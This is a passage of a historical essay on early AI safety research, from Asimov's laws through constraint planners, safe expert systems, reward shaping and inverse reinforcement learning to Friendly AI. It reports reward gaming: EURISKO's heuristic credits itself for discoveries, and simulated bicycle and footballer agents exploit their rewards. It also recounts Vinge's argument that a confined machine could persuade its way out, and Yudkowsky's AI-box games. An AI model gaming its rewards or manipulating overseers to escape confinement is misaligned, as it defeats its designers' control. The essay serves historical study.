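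Both sides are partly right. The laws state a requirement, the second of the four grades of attention, and the stories explore at length how it could go wrong. Neither is a proposal, because the fictional positronic brain provides no method for meeting the requirement. The stories also pass Skinner's test, since Asimov himself described the laws as safeguards. He needed the laws for his plots, but that doesn't matter here, because an idea can reach readers through a story as well as through a treatise.

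Asimov and Williamson were not AI researchers, and both stated their rules before the field existed. Anyone who read popular fiction could have found the idea of benevolent design in their stories, but that doesn't establish whether researchers used it.

### Clarke's test of the laws

Clarke published his analysis in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in December 1993 and January 1994. He asked whether a set of rules could reliably control machines that act partly on their own, and collected cases from Asimov's fiction in which the rules fail.

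In one story, a person tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly". The robot is much stronger than the speaker expected, so it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. In another case, someone orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it. The drinker dies of poisoning, although neither robot knowingly did any harm. In a third case, the makers of some robots have removed the ban on harmful inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

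Clarke also found a gap that he thought Asimov had not explored. If a person can order a robot to do nothing until called, a burglar may be able to disable a robot guard by giving that order.

Clarke then wrote out the extra rules that Asimov's stories seem to assume, which brought the total to seven laws. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws, and another forbids it to help build a robot that isn't subject to them. The second rule addresses a weakness in Good's 1965 argument, which required only the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile. Clarke did not explain how to enforce either rule. He warned that the longer list would make the existing problems worse and create new ones, and concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea that rules can reliably constrain robots.

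That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Asimov earned his living from stories about robots that went wrong, and a story about a robot that worked safely would not have sold. His plots can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. The poisoned milk plot is more persuasive than most because it depends on the general fact that when work is divided, each worker may know too little to see the harm.

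Clarke thought the laws might still be useful as guidelines for the people who design and run computer systems. He pointed out that the laws protect everyone equally, whereas the designers of a real system usually serve the organisation that owns it. He therefore wanted the people a system affects to have a say in its design. This is good advice about harm from the way people use machines, but it doesn't include a method for building a safe machine.

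### A planner that can refuse an order

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington supplied a method later in 1994, in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The paper describes a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road, and a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. In 2016, Etzioni argued that few experts considered superintelligent AI a threat. That argument is compatible with the 1994 paper, because the harms in the paper required very little intelligence.

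Both machines use a planner. *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) explains that a planner receives a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a sequence of actions that will achieve the goal. This definition does not distinguish harmless sequences from destructive ones. McCarthy's advice taker had the same limitation.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a numerical score for every state of the world, so that it could choose the best plan. They rejected this because the agent might have to examine every possible plan. They also thought that having the agent prove each action harmless would take too much computation. Instead, they added two simple kinds of constraint to an ordinary planner.

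The first, dont-disturb(C), protects a condition C throughout the plan. An action sequence satisfies it if, for every object that C could be about,

if C is true before the plan starts, then C is true after every step.

To protect documents, a user might choose this condition for every file f:

C: f is on backup tape, or f still exists

Suppose the agent is looking for a way to free disk space and considers deleting a file named paper.tex. This would achieve the goal. Before adding the deletion to the plan, however, the planner compares its effect with C. The file would no longer exist, so C would become false unless the file was already on tape. It isn't, so the planner has to try four responses:

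- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing and is harmless. This fails because paper.tex exists.
- *Confront.* Some actions do damage only in certain circumstances, as when moving a table breaks a vase that is standing on it. The planner can then change the circumstances first, by moving the vase. This fails because deleting a file always removes it.
- *Evade.* The planner can make the other half of C true. Here it can copy the file to tape and then delete it.
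- *Refuse.* If evasion is impossible, perhaps because there is no tape drive, the planner rejects the deletion and looks for another way to free the space.

If the agent can reach 90% only by deleting files that a dont-disturb constraint protects, it disobeys its user. The constraint therefore ranks above the user's order, as Asimov's First Law ranks above the Second.

The second constraint, restore(C), allows the agent to make C false temporarily, as long as C is true again at the end. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. This constraint ranks below the user's goal, so the agent will leave a mess if the goal requires one. The agent first plans how to achieve the goal and then adds steps to clean up. Weld and Etzioni admitted that this doesn't always work. If two actions would both achieve the goal but one would leave a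 permanent mess, the planner may choose that one in the first stage and then be unable to clean up in the second.

Checking an action against a constraint is quick. The time is proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the number of conditions in the constraint, so five effects and two conditions take about ten comparisons. But the constraints may force the planner to search much longer for an acceptable plan, or to search forever.

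A dont-disturb constraint also forbids only new damage. If a private file is already open to everyone when the agent starts work, the agent doesn't have to restrict access to it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory. This agent could not get stuck in the same way Speedy did. But the constraints leave out half of the First Law, the ban on allowing harm through inaction.

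Weld and Etzioni discussed how to restore the First Law's clause about inaction. An agent could apply the same constraints to people's actions and try to prevent violations. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying", and feared that the agent might ignore useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Such an agent would resemble the robots in *With Folded Hands*, though its reach would be limited to an office computer.

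Their scheme partly answers the complaint that nobody had explained how a machine would represent harm. A person lists the conditions that matter and the planner protects them, though the agent has no general concept of harm. One broad condition can cover damage that nobody foresaw in detail, so a rule that the road must end up clear might catch both the steamroller and the oil slick. But the planner can detect a violation only if the action's description includes the effect that causes it. The planner also relies on assumptions that would be unsafe on a busy road: that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result.

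Weld and Etzioni said their constraints might not be the right ones and their main purpose was to draw attention to the problem. They expected society to reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. The paper is a proposal, the third grade of attention, and is more complete than any proposal by Wiener or Good. It came from inside the field, appearing at the main American AI conference.

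### Who answered the call

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory considered agents that keep learning after their designers release them. Such an agent may start with a safe plan and then learn an unsafe one. Minsky had left a similar problem unsolved in 1961.

Gordon's agents check their own plans against stated rules. In her main example, two planetary rovers pass samples to a lander. Each plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of the situations an agent can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A program called a model checker searches every situation the plan could lead to and reports any in which the agent would break a rule, such as "Never delete a user's file." Designers run this check before releasing the agent, and the agent runs it again each time it learns something. If the new plan fails, the agent must repair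 it or learn in a different way.

Repeating the whole check can take too long, because the number of combined situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon proved that some kinds of learning can never make an agent break certain classes of rule, so the agent can skip the check in those cases. For other kinds of learning, she wrote programs that recheck only the parts of the plan that have changed. One of these programs ran up to half a billion times faster than the standard method. People still had to write the agents' rules.

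In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (2001), David Pynadath and Milind Tambe worked on software agents that decide when to act for their users and when to ask them. They dropped the assumption that an action's result is certain and used Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to various outcomes with known probabilities and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected value. Users could forbid or require a state or an action.

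Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) defined these constraints exactly in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. The agent must follow a policy that eventually reaches any state the user requires with probability 1 and any state the user forbids with probability 0. Forbidding the agent to decide something by itself has the same effect as ordering it to hand the decision to the user. Required states bring back some of what Weld and Etzioni had left out, because an agent can now break a constraint by doing nothing. They also make contradictions possible again, since a careless user could require and forbid the same state.

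Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm was correct and reported results from a real deployment. They cited Gordon as well as Weld and Etzioni, so later researchers were improving on an earlier technical proposal, which had not happened with the warnings of Wiener and Good. After 2005, Tambe returned to the subject with Schurr, Varakantham and others in *Asimovian Multiagents*, which applied the laws to teams of people and agents.

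Even so, this was a very small body of work. Two of the replies published before 2005 came from overlapping groups of authors, and Weld and Etzioni don't seem to have developed their constraints much further. The dangers studied were also mostly modest, such as lost files. These papers are therefore much better evidence of work on making machines do what people want than of work on machines escaping control. Other researchers in the 1990s studied safe behaviour without mentioning Asimov. Yudkowsky later rejected fixed laws in favour of designing a machine's goals.

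Asimov influenced some researchers more by drawing them into the field than by giving them safeguards. Clarke quotes a claim that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, owed his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Engelberger was in his mid-twenties when that collection came out in 1950, so he must have read the stories earlier in magazines or misremembered his age.

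Minsky was 14 when *Runaround* appeared. He is often quoted as saying that from then on he never stopped thinking about how minds might work, which was the subject of most of his research. His 1984 warning about runaway machines used four examples from fiction, one from Williamson and none from Asimov.

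## Technical work on safe behaviour under other names, 1980 to 2004

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on safe planners is easy to find because they named it after Asimov's First Law. Other researchers of the period used plainer labels, such as "validation", "hazard management", "shaping" and "risk", so searching their papers for "AI safety" turns up almost nothing. Some of them were trying to stop AI programs from injuring patients, some were puzzled by programs that pursued the wrong goal, and others were designing programs that could learn what somebody wanted.

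Few of these researchers were thinking about machines that escape control, and several were not thinking about danger at all, so their reasons for doing the work matter as much as their results.

### Computers and nuclear weapons

In 1983 the United States government announced two plans that relied on computers to make military decisions quickly. Strategic Computing was a plan for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund AI that would drive vehicles and advise pilots and naval commanders. The Strategic Defense Initiative was a proposed shield against nuclear missiles.

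In *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*, Kreitner (2025) recalls two early protests in the American magazine *The Nation*. In 1983 Stan Norris of the Center for Defense Information described plans for robots that would replace soldiers, and warned that new technology was adding to the danger of war by miscalculation. Two years later Paul Edwards, then a graduate student, argued that DARPA's plans would hand a key part of the nuclear trigger to a machine. He thought nobody could ever trust such a machine, because its programmers can't anticipate every situation.

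David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised the US missile-shield project on computing. He argued that people learn to trust large programs by using them and correcting the faults, and that nobody could use the shield's software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Norbert Wiener had made a similar point in 1960 about machines that learn to fight nuclear wars.

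In an essay from the same year, Brian Cantwell Smith recalled that an American radar station in Greenland had reported the rising Moon as a missile attack in October 1960. Smith argued that a proof of a program's correctness shows only that the program matches its specification. The radar's program could have been proved correct in this sense, because its designers had not thought of the Moon.

The members who stayed on Parnas's panel disagreed with him. They concluded that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that engineers could build and test separately.

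The critics formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and published repeatedly. But most wanted the government to drop the projects, so they had little reason to look for ways of making the programs safe. Edwards's own solution was to put weapons aside. The dispute is good evidence that computer scientists in the 1980s understood how an automated system could cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing it, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone was working on a remedy.

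### Expert systems in hospitals, factories and aircraft

Parnas also criticised AI in particular. He wrote that the rules programmers obtain by studying people are inconsistent and incomplete, and that programmers then add a new rule for each case the old ones don't cover. He said this usually produces a program whose behaviour is hard to predict. Rushby (1988) quoted this passage at the start of *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, and then looked for a remedy.

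Engineers normally check software against a written statement of what it should do. Rushby found that AI programs generally had no such statement, because their developers improved them by tinkering and never defined when they would be finished. A program's wrong diagnosis could therefore look reasonable until an autopsy revealed the error. He also quoted a description of a vicious circle in which nobody required checks on expert systems because nobody knew how to do them, and nobody learned how because the checks weren't required.

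Rushby proposed that designers specify separately how well a program should perform and how badly it is allowed to perform. The desired level of performance is often hard to define. When experts judged MYCIN, a medical program, they approved only 65% of its recommendations, but none of the nine people they judged alongside it scored more than 62.5%.

The second can be exact. Rushby's example was a program that planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft, sometimes for dropping by parachute. Nobody could easily tell whether a plan was the best possible, but every acceptable plan had to keep the aircraft balanced while the crew moved the load and dropped it. A separate program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

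Rushby noted that these minimum requirements have much in common with safety specifications. They also resemble the dont-disturb constraints that Weld and Etzioni published six years later, except that Rushby's checking program examines a plan after the planner finishes it. Both methods miss any harm that nobody wrote down, such as dropping a tank on a village.

Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency for expert systems in a second report for NASA. By 1993 there was enough research on checking such programs for O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) to write a forty-page survey, *Expert system verification and validation*, which listed human suffering among the possible consequences of a poor system. Other engineers used AI as the safeguard. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a module of if-then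 rules to carry out the safety checks for a larger system.

Engineers in factories also had to worry about time, because a correct answer that arrives too late can do as much damage as a wrong one. In *An Approach to the Design of Expert Systems for Hard Real-Time Control*, Jones and Rodd (1994) argued that commercial tools for building industrial expert systems were not reliable enough and could not fully guarantee a response in time. They designed a simpler system that allowed for redundant software, so that one failure need not stop the whole controller. Control engineers held a workshop on such problems in Hong Kong in December 1994, and Ng and Hung collected the papers in *Safety, reliability, and applications of emerging intelligent control technologies*.

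The following year Michael Rodd published an eight-page article called "Safe AI—is this possible?". His earlier paper with Jones suggests that, despite the modern-sounding title, he was more concerned with controllers that fail or respond late than with machines that have their own goals.

### A programme in medicine

The longest effort came from John Fox, a psychologist who built medical AI at a British cancer research charity. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) reported growing concern about catastrophic errors by programs that advise on decisions, and about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He cited a 1989 report by a group under Margaret Boden when discussing calls to restrict unsupervised systems where lives were at risk.

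Fox thought AI researchers had worked hard on drawing conclusions but too little on deciding how to act on them. He wanted a program to be able to report its options, its data, its assumptions and the goal of each decision, so that people could trace an error afterwards. He also thought a skilled supervisor should be able to overrule the program where practical.

In the early 1990s John Fox set up a project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). He told Muehlhauser (2014), in the interview *John Fox on AI safety*, that the project aimed to produce a general design for autonomous programs that people could trust at least as much as they would trust a competent person doing the same task. The project used medicine as its practical test. The main results appeared in *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000), which Fox wrote with Subrata Das.

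Fox and his colleagues worked in a cancer institute, and safety mattered to them because doctors would use their programs to treat patients, as Fox explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001). They chose formal logic as a foundation because it allowed them to give some guarantees of quality. They used it to build PROforma, a language in which a designer can state medical decisions and care plans precisely enough to test them and run them on a computer.

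The two adjectives in the book's title refer to different properties. A program is sound if it follows its rules correctly, but a sound program can still hurt somebody when the rules don't fit the situation. Fox and Thomson, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, listed four ways to deal with both problems:

1. rigorous software engineering, so that the underlying program is reliable;
2. quality control of the medical knowledge and the evidence for it;
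3. explicit management of hazards while the program is running;
4. documentation that lets users and others review its quality and safety.

The third goes beyond ordinary checking. If a program recommends a drug that sometimes damages the kidneys, the recommendation may be correct at first but become dangerous within days, so the program has to keep monitoring the patient's blood tests and change the plan if they get worse. Its designers don't need to foresee this particular patient, but they do need to tell the program that kidney damage is a hazard and how to recognise it.

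Fox's work counts as a programme, the highest of the four grades of attention, because Fox had funding, colleagues and more than a decade of publications that built on each other. The work came from inside AI, since Fox had been a postdoctoral researcher with Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders. The NASA reports are a smaller example. If AI safety includes preventing a medical program from killing a patient, the weak claim that nobody worked on it is false.

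Neither group, however, studied machines that resist correction or pursue their own purposes. In the 2014 interview, Fox compared his work with worries about superintelligent machines, but that later comparison does not show that RED addressed those worries.

Fox also told Muehlhauser that few people had adopted his methods for actively managing safety. He said companies that sold AI tools cared about getting and keeping customers, and he called himself naive for expecting them to accept a duty of care like drug manufacturers'. As far as he could tell, most AI professionals regarded safety either as irrelevant to interesting science or as science fiction. Safety engineers outside the field were also reluctant to get involved. In 2000 the consultant Ken Firth told a mailing list for such engineers that he gave the stock answer "you don't" to clients who wanted AI in safety-critical functions.

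The subject has since become respectable. *Safe AI* (2022), whose full title resembles Rodd's, describes how learning systems in unpredictable surroundings undermine the usual methods of safety engineering. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes a research agenda for systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. In July, the Royal Society (2026) introduced a journal issue on AI in safety-critical systems, including driving and weather forecasting. Its definition of safety, that an AI should meet its functional requirements and operate reliably, would have been familiar to Rushby.

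### Programs that collected credit without doing the job

A machine can also fail by achieving the wrong goal. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that looked for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb for making further discoveries. It gave each heuristic a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable, and used those with higher worth more often.

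EURISKO invented a heuristic whose worth quickly rose to nearly the highest possible value. Lenat could not at first see why. He then found that whenever the program made a promising discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of cheating because the heuristics could modify EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to modify. The program also produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck EURISKO deleted it early on.

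McCarthy's letter of 1972 had described a machine that controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. EURISKO's heuristic got its reward more simply, by altering a record. Lenat's protected code was a technical answer to a program that corrupts its own scoring, and it counts as a proposal under the four grades if the problem is defined that narrowly. But Lenat wanted discoveries, and he treated the episode as a curious bug that wasted the program's effort. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker later gave the incident one line in their list of AI failures, describing EURISKO as a program that had found out how to cheat.

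In 1998 the Danish physicists Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into a similar problem with a simulated bicycle. They used reinforcement learning, the kind of training by reward that Minsky had described in 1961, to teach a program to balance the bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An untrained program almost never reaches such a goal by accident, so a reward given only on arrival teaches it very little. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added small rewards for riding towards the goal, a technique that psychologists call shaping when they use it to train animals.

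In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm did not penalise the program for riding away from the target. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the target. (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker place the circles around the target instead.) The bicycle was simulated, so the circling endangered nobody, and they reported it as a practical lesson in how to train such a program.

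### A bonus that cannot mislead

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a general rule for which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing what the program should finally do. They discussed the bicycle and a simulated footballer rewarded for touching the ball. The footballer learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

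In their setting, a program moves from a situation s to another situation s′ and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later is worth 8.1 now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy earns the largest expected sum.

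Ng, Harada and Russell let the designer assign any number Φ(s) to each situation, usually a higher one where the program is nearer to success. They called Φ a potential, after the potential energy of physics. The program then receives this bonus for moving from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason becomes clear when one adds up the bonuses along a route through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

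[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the program started. Every policy gets the same total bonus from the same starting point, so the bonus can't make a worse policy rank above a better one.

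With γ = 1, the bonus is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which makes it easiest to see why circling no longer earns extra reward. As an invented example, suppose a bicycle starts 1,000 metres from its goal and rides round a loop whose nearest point to the goal is 940 metres away. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that Φ is zero at the goal.

| Part of the lap | Distance to goal | Reward for progress, no penalty | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
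|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,000 to 970 | 30 | 30 |
| Second quarter | 970 to 940 | 30 | 30 |
| Third quarter | 940 to 970 | 0 | −30 |
| Fourth quarter | 970 to 1,000 | 0 | −30 |
| Whole lap | back to 1,000 | 60 | 0 |

If a program riding a bicycle is rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalized for retreating, it earns 6,000 for riding a hundred laps and only 1,000 for riding straight to the goal. With the potential-based bonus, it earns nothing for the laps and 1,000 for reaching the goal by any route.

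Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus can't be written in this form, adding it makes the program learn the wrong policy for at least one combination of environment and original reward. Bonuses of this form are therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

Under the theorem, a properly designed bonus does not change which behaviour is best according to the original reward, whether or not that reward is what anyone wants. In Wiener's bottle factory, such a bonus would only help the machine learn to overproduce sooner. The three researchers were studying how to make learning faster, not how to choose the right reward, and they tested the method on simple grids where a program had to find its way to a goal.

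### Inferring what somebody wants

In 2000 Ng and Russell published a method for cases where nobody has written down the right reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes how someone behaves and works out what reward they seem to be maximising. If a driver always takes a 12-minute route instead of a 10-minute one that passes a school, the program can infer that avoiding the school is worth at least two minutes to her.

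The program must find a reward that makes the observed action at least as good as each alternative in every situation. Infinitely many rewards satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed actions better than the next-best ones by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards to keep the answer simple. They tested this on small simulated problems, including a grid of 25 squares.

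The 1999 theorem explains part of the difficulty. Adding any potential-based bonus to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so someone who sees only that behaviour can't tell the two rewards apart. The method also assumed that the person was acting as well as possible for her own goals, so a program using it would infer that a drunk driver wanted to swerve.

Ng and Russell gave two reasons for their interest. Scientists who model animals and people need to find out what their subjects are maximising, since a foraging bee, for example, may weigh nectar against distance and danger in unknown proportions. And an engineer who wants a program to drive well may have only a rough idea of the reward that would produce good driving. The second reason is close to Wiener's problem of specifying a purpose, and it makes the method a proposal for getting machines to do what people want. But Ng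 and Russell presented the difficulty as an obstacle to building a capable program, and did not warn that a powerful machine with the wrong reward might do serious harm.

Safety researchers later adopted imitation through inverse reinforcement learning, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list among the influential contributions on keeping AI systems under control.

Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter approached a related problem from economics in their 2002 paper "User-Agent Value Alignment", whose title now reads like one from a later decade. They began with the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another with different interests, as when a shareholder relies on a manager. They applied it to a user who delegates to an artificial agent that can perceive and do only a few things. Such an agent can't simply adopt its user's wishes, because it may have no way to represent them.

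Suppose a delivery robot can sense its speed and its distance from people, and its owner doesn't want it to frighten anybody. The robot can't detect fright. But if its actions affect fright only through speed and distance, the designer can reward it in each situation with the owner's average satisfaction in that situation. By maximising its own reward, the robot then also does the best it can for its owner. This is no longer guaranteed if the robot also frightens people in some way it can't sense, perhaps with a noisy motor. The designer then has to give it a microphone or a quieter motor. Shapiro and Shachter proved that it is always possible to create the necessary conditions.

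They wanted users to be able to trust a device, and wrote about how a user could safely leave decisions to it. Their paper is one of the period's closest matches to present-day AI safety, although it did not discuss machines more intelligent than their users. They presented it at a symposium on "Safe Learning Agents" at Stanford that year. The main American AI society held the symposium, and thus thought the subject large enough for a meeting.

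### Limiting the damage while learning

A program that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average result, so it can produce a program that runs a small risk of disaster for a small regular gain.

In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a method that considered the worst possible result rather than the average result. Suppose one road to work always takes 20 minutes, and another usually takes 10 but has a 1% chance of taking three hours. The second road takes 11.7 minutes on average, so an ordinary learner will choose it. Heger's program compares 20 minutes with three hours and chooses the first road.

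Heger's reason was that an average is the wrong measure for people who can't risk a very bad outcome. The method is extremely cautious because it ignores how unlikely that outcome is. If every action carries a tiny risk of the same catastrophe, the program has no basis for choosing between them.

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto borrowed an idea from control engineering. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system approaches the desired state. Perkins and Barto restricted the learner to actions that lower this number by at least a fixed amount.

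If the number starts at 50 and every permitted action lowers it by at least 0.5, the system must reach its goal within 100 steps. This holds however badly the program has learned so far, even if it chooses among the permitted actions at random, so learning can only improve on an acceptable result. The method was demonstrated on a simulated pendulum and robot arm.

The designer must first find a suitable function, which requires knowing a good deal about the system. Physicists have understood the equations of a pendulum for centuries, but nobody has such equations for a household. Perkins and Barto wanted programs that could learn while controlling real equipment, where an engineer needs a guarantee before switching anything on. By "safe" they meant that the system would reach its goal and avoid bad states along the way, and they did not consider whether the goal itself was good.

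Safe reinforcement learning, now one of the main branches of AI safety, grew out of control engineering, independently of Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the terms in papers on AI safety, it was one of the four clusters they found, and they described its main concern as controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments.

### Two editions of a textbook

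The clearest evidence of what the field taught its students is its standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995.

The 1995 edition ends with a section called "What if we do succeed?". It takes up about two of more than 900 pages and is mostly about legal questions. Russell and Norvig asked who is at fault when a doctor follows an expert system's bad diagnosis, and whether people must pay debts that a software agent runs up on their behalf. They mentioned Weld and Etzioni's constraints as progress towards agents that don't damage other users' files.

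In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig added a four-page section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. The six risks it covers are job losses, too much or too little leisure, the loss of people's sense of being unique, the loss of some privacy, a lack of accountability for what machines do, and the possibility that success in AI could mean the end of the human race. Under the last risk, they quote I. J. Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine. In a separate section of about two pages at the end of the book, they warn that AI at or beyond the human level could threaten people's autonomy, freedom and even survival.

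The space for the subject had roughly tripled, but it was still only about six pages out of more than 1,000. The standard course now included a danger that Minsky dealt with in a few sentences in 1961. Students got whole chapters of methods for planning, learning and vision, but the problem of keeping a machine's goals in line with its owner's was only discussed, with no methods for solving it.

Russell and Norvig thought robots would probably be no threat if people designed them properly, as agents that adopt their owners' goals. They did not explain how to design such agents, although Russell had by then worked with Ng on rewards that mislead a learner and on inferring a person's goals from behaviour.

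## Friendly AI and machine ethics, 1993 to 2005

In 2003 Russell and Norvig told students that robots would probably be no threat if people designed them properly. By then Yudkowsky had been working full-time for three years on how to design benevolent machines. Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had all described machines escaping control, but had then returned to other work. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, and he had reached the problem through science fiction and an internet mailing list rather than through AI research.

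### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA helped sponsor in March 1993. He predicted that people would be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought people's models of the future would stop working at that point.

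The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his books on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, then safely examine and use their results. Vinge rejected both methods. Against barriers, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free within a few years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, the prisoner could spend five years on each reply while his masters waited less than three minutes.

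The argument depends on the masters acting on advice they can't check. A machine that could only supply mathematical proofs, which a simple separate program then verified, would have much less influence over them. Vinge also didn't explain why the machine would want to get out, and Good hadn't explained this either in his 1970 story about the off switch.

Yudkowsky later tried to test the claim in typed conversations. He played a confined machine, and volunteers who intended to keep it locked up played its gatekeeper. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gatekeepers let him out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. In "Shut up and do the impossible!" (2008), Yudkowsky reported losing two further games. He did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers, and five games are very few. But his three wins,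 without any million-fold advantage in speed, do suggest that a gatekeeper's resolve is an unreliable barrier.

Vinge objected to built-in rules because he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so rivals would build the unrestricted kind. A legal ban would fail too, in his view, because somebody else would ignore it and build the machine first. The same objection applies to any safeguard that reduces a machine's performance, including Weld and Etzioni's constraints, which could force a planner to do extra searching.

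Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of an intelligence explosion, apparently unaware that Good had done so in 1970. Vinge advised working on ways to use computers to make people more intelligent, for instance by letting teams of people and machines enter chess tournaments. His only remark on benevolent design was that people were still free to set the initial conditions, and he didn't suggest what a machine's goals should be.

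### The Extropians list

Subscribers to the extropians mailing list took Vinge's idea very seriously. The public part of the list's archive contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate there on Vinge's essay. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve 15 messages from the debate by eight people, including two each from Vinge and Yudkowsky. The selection opens with Hal Finney asking whether people could understand minds much greater than their own.

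For example, a record of the list's early years exists, but nobody can search it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline found that the public copy goes back only to 1996. Yudkowsky once protested that somebody had thrown the old messages away. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, replied in *Re: Nextropians* that he had practically everything since the list began in 1991 or 1992.

The public copies of the Extropians mailing list are still missing some years, including 1993, when Vinge gave his talk. *A double feature on the Extropians* reports that the surviving messages already contained a surprising amount of today's debate about AI and human extinction in 1996. If so, some of that debate had probably begun in the missing years. It also names Minsky as a prominent member, which would have given the list a direct link to AI research. But the subscribers were mostly talking in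 their spare time, and nobody worked on machine safety as a job.

### From haste to Friendly AI

In *Sites* (1996), a message he sent to the list at 17, Yudkowsky announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity", which offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he listed the technologies and resources this would require and proposed an institution to do the work.

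He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines, its stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders therefore intended to build the AI themselves, with safety as a requirement. In 2001 they launched a programming language, Flare, to help build it.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled once believing that a superintelligence would be too clever to be corrupted. Even after he accepted that benevolence needed work, he did not really believe he could fail. In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that, to the extent they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. He decided he had to tell people that he was not ready to write code, an admission that he thought greatly lowered an AI designer's status.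 The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

His most detailed work on safety dates from before that change of mind, when he was still in favour of going fast.

### A machine that doubts its own goals

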